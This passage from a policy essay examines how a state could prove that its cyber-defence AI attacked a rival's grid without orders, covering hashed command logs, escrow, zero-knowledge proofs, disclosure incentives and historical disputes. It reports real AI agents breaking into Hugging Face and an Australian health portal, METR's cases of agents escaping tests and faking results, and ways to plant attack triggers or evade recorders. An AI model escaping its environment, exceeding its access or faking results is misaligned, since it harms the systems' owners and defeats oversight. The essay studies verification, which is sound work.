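A military would also have much less time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July, according to Willison. The blogger Zvi points out in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that Hugging Face had reported the hack to the authorities by then. The outside report appeared 44 days after the attack ended. State B has only hours, and on the first morning State A might not know that its own AI was responsible.

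Silence from State A's staff would also be weaker evidence that no secret order existed. An OpenAI researcher who knew of such an order could resign and talk to a newspaper, but a State A officer who did so might go to prison. The nine researchers who spoke to METR and Redwood also had their employer's permission to discuss the incident openly. State A's officers would need similar permission, and State B would wonder what they had been ordered not to discuss.

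The 2026 incidents make it harder for State B to dismiss the idea that an AI attacked without orders. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. A government could cite those cases in its defence whether or not it had ordered the attack.

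## Selective disclosure, secrecy and silence

OpenAI chose the transcripts that outside investigators read, and State A would likewise want to choose the log entries that State B reads. One good reason is that a command record shows how State A's military defends its networks, including against State B. But choosing the entries would also let State A mislead State B, even if every entry is genuine and matches the notary's hashes.

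A state could release records from only a narrow period. A log that starts at midnight would omit a watch officer's instruction at 23:05 to strike back, and a standing authority issued three weeks earlier. The state could also release the log of the cyber-defence AI but withhold the log of the planning software that sent the AI its targets.

Redactions can reverse an entry's meaning. Suppose the full entry is "Do not act outside our own networks unless intruders are using the grid operator's servers." If State A blacks out everything after "networks", a conditional permission to attack becomes a ban. A summary can do the same. If State A reports that its officers gave 14 instructions that night, "all of them defensive", State B can't check that description without the original instructions.

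### An escrow for orders

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites before disarmament talks went far, but North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would become a target list if the talks collapsed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposed that North Korea commit to a complete declaration at the start and reveal it one site at a time.

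1. North Korea lays a grid over its map, with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart. This gives 151,200 points, of which perhaps 100 to 200 hold a site.
2. For each point, it hashes a description of what is there together with a secret random number. The result is called a commitment. Empty points get one too.
3. It joins all the commitments in a Merkle tree and publishes the root, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper.
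4. When it is ready to reveal a site, it hands over the description, the random number and the hashes that connect that point to the root. Inspectors check the hashes, then visit the site and compare it with the description.

The random numbers prevent anyone from identifying hidden entries by guessing their contents. Without them, an American analyst could hash the words "no site here", look for that hash in the tree and rule out every empty point. State B could likewise guess an order such as "disable the Northport substation", hash it and compare, so State A should add a random number to every entry it deposits.

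A point's coordinates fix its place in the tree, so North Korea has to commit to something about every point, even if only that nothing is there. A command record could use times and channels instead of coordinates. If State A's AI accepts instructions through 30 channels, each hour has 1,800 places, one for every minute of every channel. The place for 01:50 on the colonel's console contains either an instruction or a commitment to "no instruction". State A can open that place with 11 hashes without revealing anything about the other 1,799 places.

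State B can then pick the hours, so State A can no longer choose only those that make it look good. Philippe and colleagues expect the same argument over who picks the sites. North Korea would prefer to begin with sites the Americans already know about, while the Americans would learn more from a random choice. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests using public random number generators when a state wants to show that some of its missile silos are empty, so that nobody has to trust the state's selection.

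Random choice works less well for orders. State B would ask for the hours just before the blackout anyway, but it doesn't know when State A might have granted a standing authority. If State A did so at some point in the previous three weeks (504 hours), opening 24 of those hours at random gives State B less than a 5% chance of finding the grant.

The escrow also allows each commitment to have layers. In the nuclear version, the outer layer gives a site's type, location and status, and contains the hash of an inner layer with the number of warheads and the quantities of uranium and plutonium. State A's outer layer could give the sender's rank and the kind of instruction, and its inner layer could hold the text. State A could open the outer layer for all three weeks and the text only for the entries State B picks. State B would learn how busy State A's officers had been, which is a real drawback,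 but not what they said in the other entries. State B should ask for the text of some entries labelled "routine", because State A writes the labels.

State B could also abuse its right to choose by asking for the hours when it thinks State A was running an unrelated operation. The two states would need to agree on a limit in advance, perhaps every minute of the 12 hours before an attack and a fixed number of earlier entries.

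The escrow can also combine two hash functions so that the result is secure as long as either function is. State A and State B could each propose one, so neither has to worry that the other proposed a function knowing of a secret weakness in it.

The comparison with nuclear sites fails when State B suspects that something is missing. If the Americans detect suspicious activity at a place, they can name its coordinates, and North Korea must show whether it declared a site there. If it didn't, inspectors go and look. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure gives North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start. State B could similarly name 01:50 and the colonel's console. But if State A opens the entry for that time and console and it reads "no instruction", inspectors can't check whether that is true, because a spoken order, unlike a hidden bunker, is no longer there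 when they arrive.

None of this has had a real test between rivals, although the idea is not new. In 1990, Richard Garwin proposed using commitments to declare NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe, as Perry and Zhukov note in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025).

### Proving statements about hidden entries

State A may not want to open even the entries State B picks, but it could use a zero-knowledge proof to answer a question about them. State B might ask whether any instruction between 20:00 and 02:14 contains an address on its grid operator's network. The two sides would write this question as a small program. State A would run the program on the hidden entries and produce a proof that the answer is "no" and that the entries are the ones under the deposited root. State B would check the proof without seeing the entries. Searching a few thousand lines of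 text takes far less computation than running an AI model, so this proof should be much quicker to produce than the proofs for replay, which take weeks.

Perry and Zhukov designed a similar system for nuclear warheads. It gives warheads a cryptographic "passport", and a state uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that it is respecting a treaty's limits without revealing the data on the warheads.

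State A could use such proofs to show that every instruction carried the signature of an officer on the deposited list, that nobody changed the AI's prohibitions that week, or that all its instructions came through the 30 declared channels. It could also prove how many words it had blacked out of an entry.

State A has read its log, so if it chooses the question, it can choose one with a convenient answer. A proof that no instruction contains the word "substation" is worthless if the colonel wrote "proceed with item 6". State B should therefore write the questions, or both states should agree on a list before any attack. State B would still have to anticipate how an officer might phrase an order. A human reader would probably notice an odd sentence like "proceed with item 6", but State B isn't allowed to read the log.

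A proof of this kind also covers only the log's contents, so it can't expose an order that the clerk logged as a routine check. Nuclear proofs have the same limit, because a warhead that never received a passport doesn't appear in any calculation. Perry and Zhukov accept that their system has to work alongside other treaty monitoring.

### The British orders in the Corfu Channel

Governments have often had to decide whether to show their military orders to an accuser. In May 1946, Albanian guns fired on British cruisers in the strait between Corfu and Albania. On 22 October, four British warships sailed through the same strait. Two struck mines, and 44 men died. Britain sued Albania at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and Albania replied that the voyage had violated its sovereignty. Foreign ships had a right of "innocent passage" through the strait, but Albania argued that these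 ships had come to provoke it, so the case depended partly on why they were there.

One of Britain's own exhibits mentioned a set of orders called XCU, and the court asked to see them. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The court would not infer from the refusal that the ships had orders to spy on Albania's defences, and it pointed out that the British cruisers had done nothing hostile even after the mines exploded. It ruled that the October passage was innocent.

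The orders are now public, and Carty (2004) reprints them in *The Corfu Channel Case*. The admiral wrote that the purpose was "to test the Albanian reactions". His men were to be at action stations, and aircraft would be ready to direct the ships' fire at five possible gun positions, which the British had identified from air photographs. He hoped to complete any retaliation within an hour. But the orders also banned any action against Albanian forces "unless and until they commit a hostile act", and required the gunners to avoid damaging civilian property.

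Much of this would have helped Britain, since it shows that nobody had ordered an unprovoked attack. Ministers withheld it because they expected the rest to lose them the case. The attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, thought disclosure would probably cost Britain its damages. He complained bitterly about suppressing evidence but went along with it. The lord chancellor argued that "pure honesty" required Britain to hand the orders over. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, sided with the navy, which had privately conceded that its security objections were not strong enough to justify refusing to show the orders to the judges alone.

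Carty thinks the deception was probably unnecessary, because the court said that a voyage to test Albania's attitude could still be innocent. State B can learn from this that a government citing "security" may have another reason for withholding its orders, and that it may be hiding something less serious than an order to attack.

The British lawyers also considered releasing a redacted copy. The really secret passages were very short, so Eric Beckett, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, suggested enlarging the blanks to make them look longer. A hash tree can prevent this trick. If State A numbers each sentence of an order and hashes it separately, State B can see how many sentences are missing and where. State A has to hash the sentences when it makes the record, because a redacted page won't match the hash of the whole page.

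Before it knew what its orders contained, Britain told the UN Security Council that the voyage was a normal part of the fleet's autumn cruise, and it denied having flown reconnaissance over Albania. London seems to have obtained the orders from the Mediterranean fleet only in 1948, two years after the explosions, and Beckett admitted that he had relied on what the Admiralty told him. State A's foreign minister could make the same mistake at 06:00 the morning after the blackout. The minister would be wiser to say "we have found no order so far" and give a time for the next statement.

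The court could overlook the missing orders because the ships' behaviour that day was reassuring. State B has no such reassurance, because the behaviour it saw was an attack on its power grid.

### Serbia's redacted minutes

Bosnia accused Serbia of responsibility for genocide during the war of the 1990s. To prove it, Bosnia had to connect the killings to decisions in Belgrade, and the minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council were an obvious source of evidence. Serbia supplied some of these documents but blacked out parts that it called military secrets. Bosnia asked the court to order full copies. It also argued that because Serbia was withholding the text, Serbia should have to prove that the acts were not attributable to it.

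The ICJ (2007) refused to order the full copies. It reasoned that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, and it kept to the usual rule that a party asserting a fact must prove it. For charges this grave, it required "fully conclusive" evidence. On the redactions, it said only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions. It then found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia had committed it. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softic, gave a similar account of the refusal in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*

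The court's vice-president thought this was badly wrong. In the *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007), he wrote that the full minutes would probably have shed light on the hardest points to prove, Serbia's intent and its control over the killers. If Serbia would not produce them, he argued, the court should have shifted the burden of proof or allowed itself to infer more from the other evidence. He quoted the Corfu Channel judgment, which said that when one state has exclusive control of the place where the evidence is, its victim should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". The judges in that case applied this to Albania, which controlled the coast beside the minefield, but they inferred very little from Britain's refusal to produce its orders.

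The dissent seems more convincing for a command record, because State A has exclusive control of its own headquarters and State B has no tribunal archive to consult. But the majority's caution is also reasonable, because a blacked-out line might contain an informant's name, and a court that always assumed the worst would punish states for keeping legitimate secrets. One compromise would be to let only the judges read the line. Britain's lawyers considered this for XCU, but feared that the judges from communist countries would pass the orders on.

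State B's leaders don't have to follow the court's rules, so they can treat a redaction as evidence of guilt. They will also have to decide within hours, whereas the Bosnian case took 14 years.

### The recordings of flight 007

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. The United States had intercepted the fighter pilots' radio messages and played them at the UN Security Council on 6 September. The US transcript contained no sign of warning shots. Five days later, the State Department issued a revised transcript in which the pilot reported firing bursts from his cannon some minutes before he launched his missiles.

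This supported part of the Soviet account, although the pilot later said that his shells were not tracers, so the airliner's crew probably could not have seen them. More fundamentally, the recording contained the pilots' words but not those of the ground controllers giving them orders.

The Soviet Union behaved worse. It recovered the airliner's flight recorders from the seabed that autumn but hid this for nine years, and its ships pretended to keep searching. Documents that Russia released in 1992 show that the defence minister and the head of the KGB advised against handing them over, partly because each side could have used the data to argue its own case. Moscow had insisted for years that the airliner was on a spying mission, but after Russia gave the tapes to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the organization's 1993 report found no sign that the crew knew they were off course.

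The American correction looked bad, but it was possible only because the original recording still existed. State A might also publish a hurried transcript and then find a mistake in it. If it had deposited the hash of the audio, State B could listen to the same recording and judge whether the mistake was honest. State A's records could also be one-sided, like the conversation missing the controllers' half. It could appear generous by releasing everything the AI sent that night, yet omit every order by withholding what the AI received.

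### What silence suggests

State B has to interpret what State A withholds as well as what it releases. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, gave a reason to assume the worst about withheld information. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it.

Their argument can be applied to five accused states whose records, if disclosed, would make readers 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% confident that nobody ordered an attack. If all five stay silent, readers assume the average, 50%. The states with the two best records can do better than that, so they disclose. The average of the remaining three is now 30%, so the state with the 50% record discloses too. The last two then average 20%, so the state with the 30% record also discloses. Only the worst record stays hidden, and readers know it is the worst because every other state has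 disclosed.

Readers can treat a state's silence as an admission if disclosure costs nothing, nobody can forge a record and readers know that every state has one. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this inference fails without the last condition. In his model, some company managers have no news to report and can't prove it. Managers with bad news can stay silent too, and investors can't tell the two groups apart. Robert Verrecchia had found in 1983 that a cost of disclosure has a similar effect.

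An accused state that is innocent, State A, may have no log to show because the system that attacked had no recorder, or because the fault that caused the attack also destroyed the log. It may also have a perfect log but withhold it because it would show State B how to break into its networks.

State B can roughly estimate how much State A's silence should raise its suspicion. Suppose it starts out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, and imagines 100 guilty states and 100 innocent ones. If no guilty state discloses its record and 70 of the innocent ones do, the silent group consists of 100 guilty states and 30 innocent ones. State A's silence then raises the probability that it ordered the attack from 50% to 77%. That is a strong reason for suspicion, but inferring guilt from silence would still be wrong in almost a quarter of cases.

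The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Probability of an order before State A responds | Share of innocent states that disclose | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 70% | 77% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 70% | 27% |

Nobody knows what share of innocent states would disclose their command records, because no state has been in this position. The Corfu case suggests that the share could be well below 100% even where disclosure is possible. If hardly any innocent state would disclose, a state's silence is almost no evidence that it ordered the attack.

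Guilty states may also disclose logs with the order left out. If 20 of the 100 guilty states did this convincingly, there would be a 73% chance that a silent state had given the order. Worse for State A, a clean log would no longer clear it completely. State B would see clean logs from 20 guilty and 70 innocent states, leaving a 22% chance that State A gave the order.

State A's silence at 04:00 may only mean that its engineers are still looking for the right server, but silence is much harder to excuse once the state has missed a deadline it agreed to in peacetime.

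### When disclosure is too dangerous

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that most arms control fails because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show a rival that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that the rival could use the information against that state in a war. For some weapons, no level of monitoring meets both conditions. Their cases include Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, where inspections that could reassure Iraq's enemies could also help those enemies attack it.

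State A's worst problem is disclosing its AI's standing authority. State A could prove that the blackout fell outside what its AI was allowed to do by disclosing the rules on when the AI may strike back, at whom and how hard, but State B could then use those rules to cause another attack. If the rules allow the AI to disable any military network from which intruders are entering, State B can break into State C's military network, attack State A from there and let State A's AI hit State C.

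Explicit orders are easier to disclose. State A can release the entries from the night of the blackout, most of which will be out of date within weeks, and change any frequencies, passwords and call signs they mention. Changing how its AI responds to an attack is harder, because that may depend on years of training.

Escrow and zero-knowledge proofs let State A reveal less, which makes a bargain more likely. State A could prove that its rules excluded civilian power grids without revealing which targets they allowed. But State B would be relying on State A's definition of a civilian grid, and might reasonably ask to see it. If the attacked substation also supplied an air base, that definition would determine whether the rules forbade the attack.

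Better tools for hiding secrets make silence stronger evidence that a state gave an order. If State A can answer State B's questions without revealing anything sensitive, secrecy is no longer much of an excuse for refusing, so more innocent states will answer. In the table, when the share of innocent states that disclose rises from 70% to 95%, the probability that a silent state gave an order rises from 77% to 95%.

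### Why a state might keep no record

The same arithmetic gives some governments a reason not to build the system. If State A is known to have no recorder, its silence after an attack leaves State B's suspicion at 50%. Once State A announces a recorder, innocent states in its position disclose 70% of the time, so silence raises State B's suspicion to 77%. An innocent State A still gains on average, because it clears itself completely in 70 cases out of 100 and faces 77% suspicion in the other 30, for an average of 23%. A guilty State A does worse, because State B's suspicion rises from 50% to 77% every time.

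A government should therefore want a recorder if it is sure it will never order such an attack, but not if it wants to keep the option of a deniable one. State B would be going too far if it concluded that any state without a recorder is planning an attack, because an honest state can also decide that the record is too tempting a target for spies or that the recorder might slow its defences.

Individual officers have their own reasons to object to recorders. A log showing when the duty commander opened an alert could support State A's denial and also help convict the commander. The people who decide whether to install recorders are often the people whose decisions the recorders would capture. During the Corfu case, the Admiralty argued that 999 out of 1,000 international disputes involving the navy never reach a court, and that the rare exception should not change the rule about producing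 documents.

Officers who expect outsiders to read their orders may also write them differently. After the XCU orders caused so much trouble, Beckett wrote that the navy should have planned a more innocent voyage, and that London should also have told the commander to frame his orders so that Britain would come out of any incident with "the cleanest hands possible". An officer who took this advice today would type something harmless into the recorder and explain the rest over the telephone. The record would be technically complete but much less useful than the candid one that Britain hid.

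As a compromise, State A could keep a full log for its own engineers but deposit no hashes outside the country. It could then investigate its own accidents, disclose the log if it helped its case and otherwise deny that the log existed. Many militaries would probably find this attractive. But without an outside deposit, State B would have little reason to accept the log when State A most needed it to, after an attack State A had not ordered.

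## Whether a rival would accept the evidence

Suppose State A did deposit its hashes abroad. At 09:00 the day after the blackout, it gives State B a clean record, one in which every hash matches and nothing amounts to an order. State B's analysts know that a guilty government would try to produce the same thing, so they must work out how much the record should change their minds.

### What a clean record should change

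Whether a rival would accept a clean record depends on how often guilty states would produce one, compared with innocent states. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of innocent states and 40% of guilty ones would have a clean record. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 (40% divided by 80%), meaning that a clean record is half as likely if State A ordered the attack as if nobody did.

State B combines this ratio with its prior, the probability it gave to an order before it saw the record. A prior of 50% is like having 100 guilty states and 100 innocent ones. Clean records come from 40 of the guilty states and 80 of the innocent ones, so the probability of an order falls to 40 in 120, or 33%. If the prior is 90%, there are 900 guilty states for every 100 innocent ones. Then 360 of the 440 clean records come from guilty states, and State B is still 82% sure that there was an order.

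Better design might cut the guilty states' success rate to 5%. State B would then see the same record and put the probability of guilt at 6% or 36%, depending on its initial estimate.

| Innocent states with a clean record | Guilty states with a clean record | Result from a 50% prior | Result from a 90% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 33% | 82% |
| 100% | 40% | 29% | 78% |
| 80% | 5% | 6% | 36% |

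Several protections reduce the guilty states' figure. Deposits every minute leave little time to rewrite entries, and a recorder on every input makes it harder to give an order off the record. If State B picks the hours it sees, State A can't hide the bad ones. Spare recorders, well-guarded signing keys and explicit prohibitions raise the innocent states' figure. As the middle row shows, even perfect reliability among innocent states helps State A much less than making cheating difficult.

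A stricter design casts more suspicion on an innocent state whose record is not clean, perhaps because a recorder failed. Under the weaker design, 60% of guilty states and 20% of innocent ones lack a clean record, so a rival that initially put the probability of guilt at 50% would raise it to 75% on learning that the state lacks one. Under the stricter design, the rival would raise it to 83%.

If State B's leader thinks that hitting an innocent country would be three times as bad as leaving a real attack unanswered, the leader should retaliate only when the probability that the attack was ordered is above 75%. A leader who initially put that probability at 90% would still retaliate after seeing a clean record from the weaker design, but not after seeing one from the stricter design. A leader who started at 50% would not have retaliated even without the record. The record therefore matters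 most when the rival is suspicious, although a suspicious rival is also the hardest to convince.

### Jervis on signals and hard-to-fake evidence

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished two kinds of behaviour from which states learn about each other. "Signals" are statements and gestures whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, so a dishonest government can send them as easily as an honest one. An "index" is behaviour that observers believe is tied to a state's real abilities or intentions, and is therefore hard to fake. A state's denial that it ordered an attack is a signal, and a command record is an attempt to turn that denial into an index.

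Jervis warned that states manipulate an index once they know that a rival relies on it. If State B announces that it will judge State A by the console logs, State A's planners know to keep the order away from the consoles. This weakness doesn't affect evidence that nobody created to persuade State B. If the blackout was the opening move of a war, State A would probably be preparing its ships and aircraft too, and State B could look for this by satellite within hours. Quiet airfields would be some evidence against a planned war, though not against a single act of sabotage.

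In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and carefully planned than it is. They know about the confusion in their own ministries but see only what the rival ends up doing. State B's leaders might therefore find it hard to imagine that State A lost control of its AI, even if their own engineers have had similar trouble.

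Jervis thought it was sometimes rational to interpret new evidence in light of old beliefs. Starting out 90% confident that State A ordered the attack can be reasonable if State A has sabotaged power grids before. It is less reasonable to treat a clean record as proof that the conspirators were careful. A reader who does this is assuming that guilty states produce clean records as often as innocent ones, which makes the likelihood ratio 1, so no clean record could change that reader's mind.

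Suspicion of a prepared alibi is harder to dismiss, because a state that plans an attack can prepare the evidence at the same time. It can also defeat several checks with one trick. For example, if State A has found harmless-looking inputs that make its model attack, it can pass both the search for orders and the replay. State B might then treat the two results as independent evidence for the denial, even though both tests have the same weakness. State B should multiply the two likelihood ratios only if cheating on one test would not also help State A pass the other.

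Few national leaders can check a hash tree themselves, so they have to trust advisers, who may disagree about whether State A's engineers could have compromised the recorder. Suppose State B's leader thinks there is a 10% chance that they did, in which case every guilty state would have a clean record. The chance that a guilty state would have a clean record then rises from 5% to 14.5%. After seeing a clean record, a leader who was 90% sure that State A ordered the attack would be 62% sure instead of 36%, so the doubt about the recorder removes about half of the record's effect.

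Peacetime trials could reduce that doubt. State B's engineers might try to slip an order past a test copy of the recorder while State A's operators ran it. If 59 varied attempts all failed, State B could be about 95% confident that attempts like these succeed less than 5% of the time. Real attackers might have better methods, but State B would at least have an estimate from its own tests. Its leaders would also have seen the equipment before they had to rely on it.

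Domestic politics can change the decision even if everyone agrees on the probabilities. Hospitals may have lost power, and the opposition may be calling the government weak. If leaving a real attack unanswered would now be twice as bad for the leader as hitting an innocent country, the leader will retaliate when the probability that the accused state ordered the attack is above 33%. The stricter design leaves that probability at 36%, so it would not prevent retaliation.

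Some governments will also want to blame State A, for example to justify an attack they had already planned. A record won't stop them, but it may persuade State C and State B's allies not to join in. Other leaders want to avoid a war and need a reason they can give in public. A record that State C has checked could be useful to them even if their own analysts still have doubts.

### The recorded data from Iran Air flight 655

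On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The United States said that the crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter, so the dispute was about intent, not about whether the captain had given the order to fire.

At a press conference that day, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been outside the commercial air corridor and descending towards the ship. Several crew members also told investigators that it had been descending. But the ship's own recorded data showed that the airliner had been inside the corridor, climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Information from another American warship agreed with this data. The Navy's investigators suggested that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted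 what their instruments showed.

The Pentagon published the investigation's report on 19 August, with classified passages removed. The flight-path data were persuasive because they embarrassed the government that released them. They proved the country's top officer wrong, and a forger working for the US Navy would be unlikely to have invented data that did so.

The tapes could not show what the captain had believed, which was the question that mattered most to Iran. They may even have increased suspicion, since Iranians who doubted that such an advanced warship could mistake an airliner for a fighter could now point out that its computers had the right information. State A could have the same problem if its record shows that the AI correctly labelled the substation as civilian before attacking it. Some readers will attribute the attack to a fault, and others to a decision by the state.

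Iran's government kept calling the shooting deliberate, and in 1989 it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. American credibility suffered again in 1992, when Crowe acknowledged on television that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters when it fired, which the Pentagon had not disclosed in 1988. The recorded flight path was still accurate, but Iran had another reason to wonder what else the missing passages contained.

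### India's missile and Australia's health portal

On 9 March 2022, an Indian missile flew into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu. It damaged property but killed nobody. Pakistan's military had tracked the missile on radar. The next day, the military showed journalists the flight path and said the missile was unarmed.

India said nothing in public until 11 March. Its defence ministry then announced that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the accidental launch, called the incident deeply regrettable and promised an inquiry. Pakistan replied that an internal inquiry was not enough and asked for a joint one. It asked India for the missile's type and flight path, whether the missile could self-destruct, and why India had not warned Pakistan immediately. It also asked whether India's armed forces had really been in control of the missile, or whether "rogue elements"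 had launched it.

India did not agree to a joint inquiry. In August it announced that it had dismissed three air force officers who had departed from standard procedures. It did not publish the inquiry's report, and its explanation had changed from a malfunction to human error. Pakistan called the outcome unsatisfactory and repeated its request for a joint inquiry. The US State Department, by contrast, had said within days that it saw no sign of anything but an accident.

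India had offered conclusions without the records behind them, so Pakistan's refusal to accept them is weak evidence of how it would have received launcher data or a maintenance log. Pakistan also held back from retaliating before it had any Indian explanation. A single unarmed missile that had done little harm was unlikely to be the start of a war. A state facing a blackout across its power grid would not have the same reassurance.

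Suspicion is much lower between allies. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. According to VOA, Australia described it as a breach by an OpenAI agent. Neither report mentions any suspicion that anyone in the United States had ordered it.

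Australia hardly needed a command record to rule out an American attack. If it had put the probability of one at 1% beforehand, a record from the weaker of the two hypothetical designs would have lowered that only to about 0.5%. The case is therefore weak evidence of how China would react to a similar explanation from the US armed forces.

### Minutes to decide and months to verify

The Navy's report on flight 655 appeared 47 days after the plane was shot down. India took two days to admit that the missile was its own and 167 days to announce its inquiry's findings. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning that an AI attack could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government was behind it.

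The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Their 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The side whose weapon is involved must make every effort to destroy it or make it harmless. Urgent messages go over the hotline between the two capitals. The agreement contains no procedure for proving that an incident was an accident, so how useful a warning is depends on how much the other side trusts it.

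The Straits Times article covers two September 2026 proposals from participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes to ban AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants both countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the term for different levels of autonomy.

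Jiang's other proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is valuable because it is usually the only honest answer in the first hour. As The Straits Times describes them, neither of Jiang's proposals would require a government to support its message with evidence.

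A hotline also works only if somebody answers it. Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote in War on the Rocks that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A command record could help if the two states agreed beforehand to send hashes and selected entries automatically, because a junior officer would then not have to ask permission to reassure a rival.

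The evidence would still have to arrive in stages. State A might aim for something like this schedule.

| Time after the attack | What State A provides | What State B can check |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | A warning that the act was unauthorised or is under investigation; the AI's shutdown | Whether the attack stops |
| Hours | Log entries for the preceding 12 hours, with the notary's confirmation | Whether the entries match deposits made before the attack |
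| Days | The deposited model, for a joint replay | Whether the model attacks again on the recorded inputs |
| Weeks or months | Standing authorities, training records and interviews | Whether State A had permitted or trained this behaviour |

The early evidence is also the weakest. State B could know by noon that the night's log was genuine, but not yet whether a commander had approved attacks of this kind three weeks earlier. It gains by waiting if it can restore power and block further intrusions in the meantime. But if it believes a second attack is about to disable its air defences, even a perfect replay the following week would come too late.

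State A's first message is also more convincing if it is a warning at 02:20, before State B has traced the intrusion, than if it is a denial at 09:00. A government that hoped to remain unidentified would not volunteer that the attack came from its network, although one that had planned to blame its AI might.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. China's commerce ministry then said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within a week of Bessent's proposal, both governments announced that they had agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents.

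ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely. The main difference is that China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents" and the White House of "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither announcement defines "incident". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. These might suit the blackout better than a channel that grew out of trade talks.

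Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for notifying each other, and probably dedicated technical staff. He suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could be one trigger for notification. He also thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, focused on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

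The Chinese commentary channel Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) raised similar questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which said that the November talks should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen if a government failed to report. The last item is the most ambitious, because penalizing a government for failing to report would make its silence easier to interpret.

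The evidence problem came up in public before the talks. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November that if AI agents broke into sensitive systems in either country, neither government had a clear way to show the other that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. Two days later, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify a threshold, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert.

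Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump said he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions.

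The separate AI dialogue may not have taken place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News group, said the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. But in December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Shenzhen summit. At a forum in Hong Kong, the Chinese AI expert Gong Ke was still urging the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. The two countries do not seem to have publicly agreed on thresholds, staffing or evidence since the September announcement.

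An agreement from the Shenzhen meeting could make an American or Chinese denial harder to believe. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anybody would monitor compliance.

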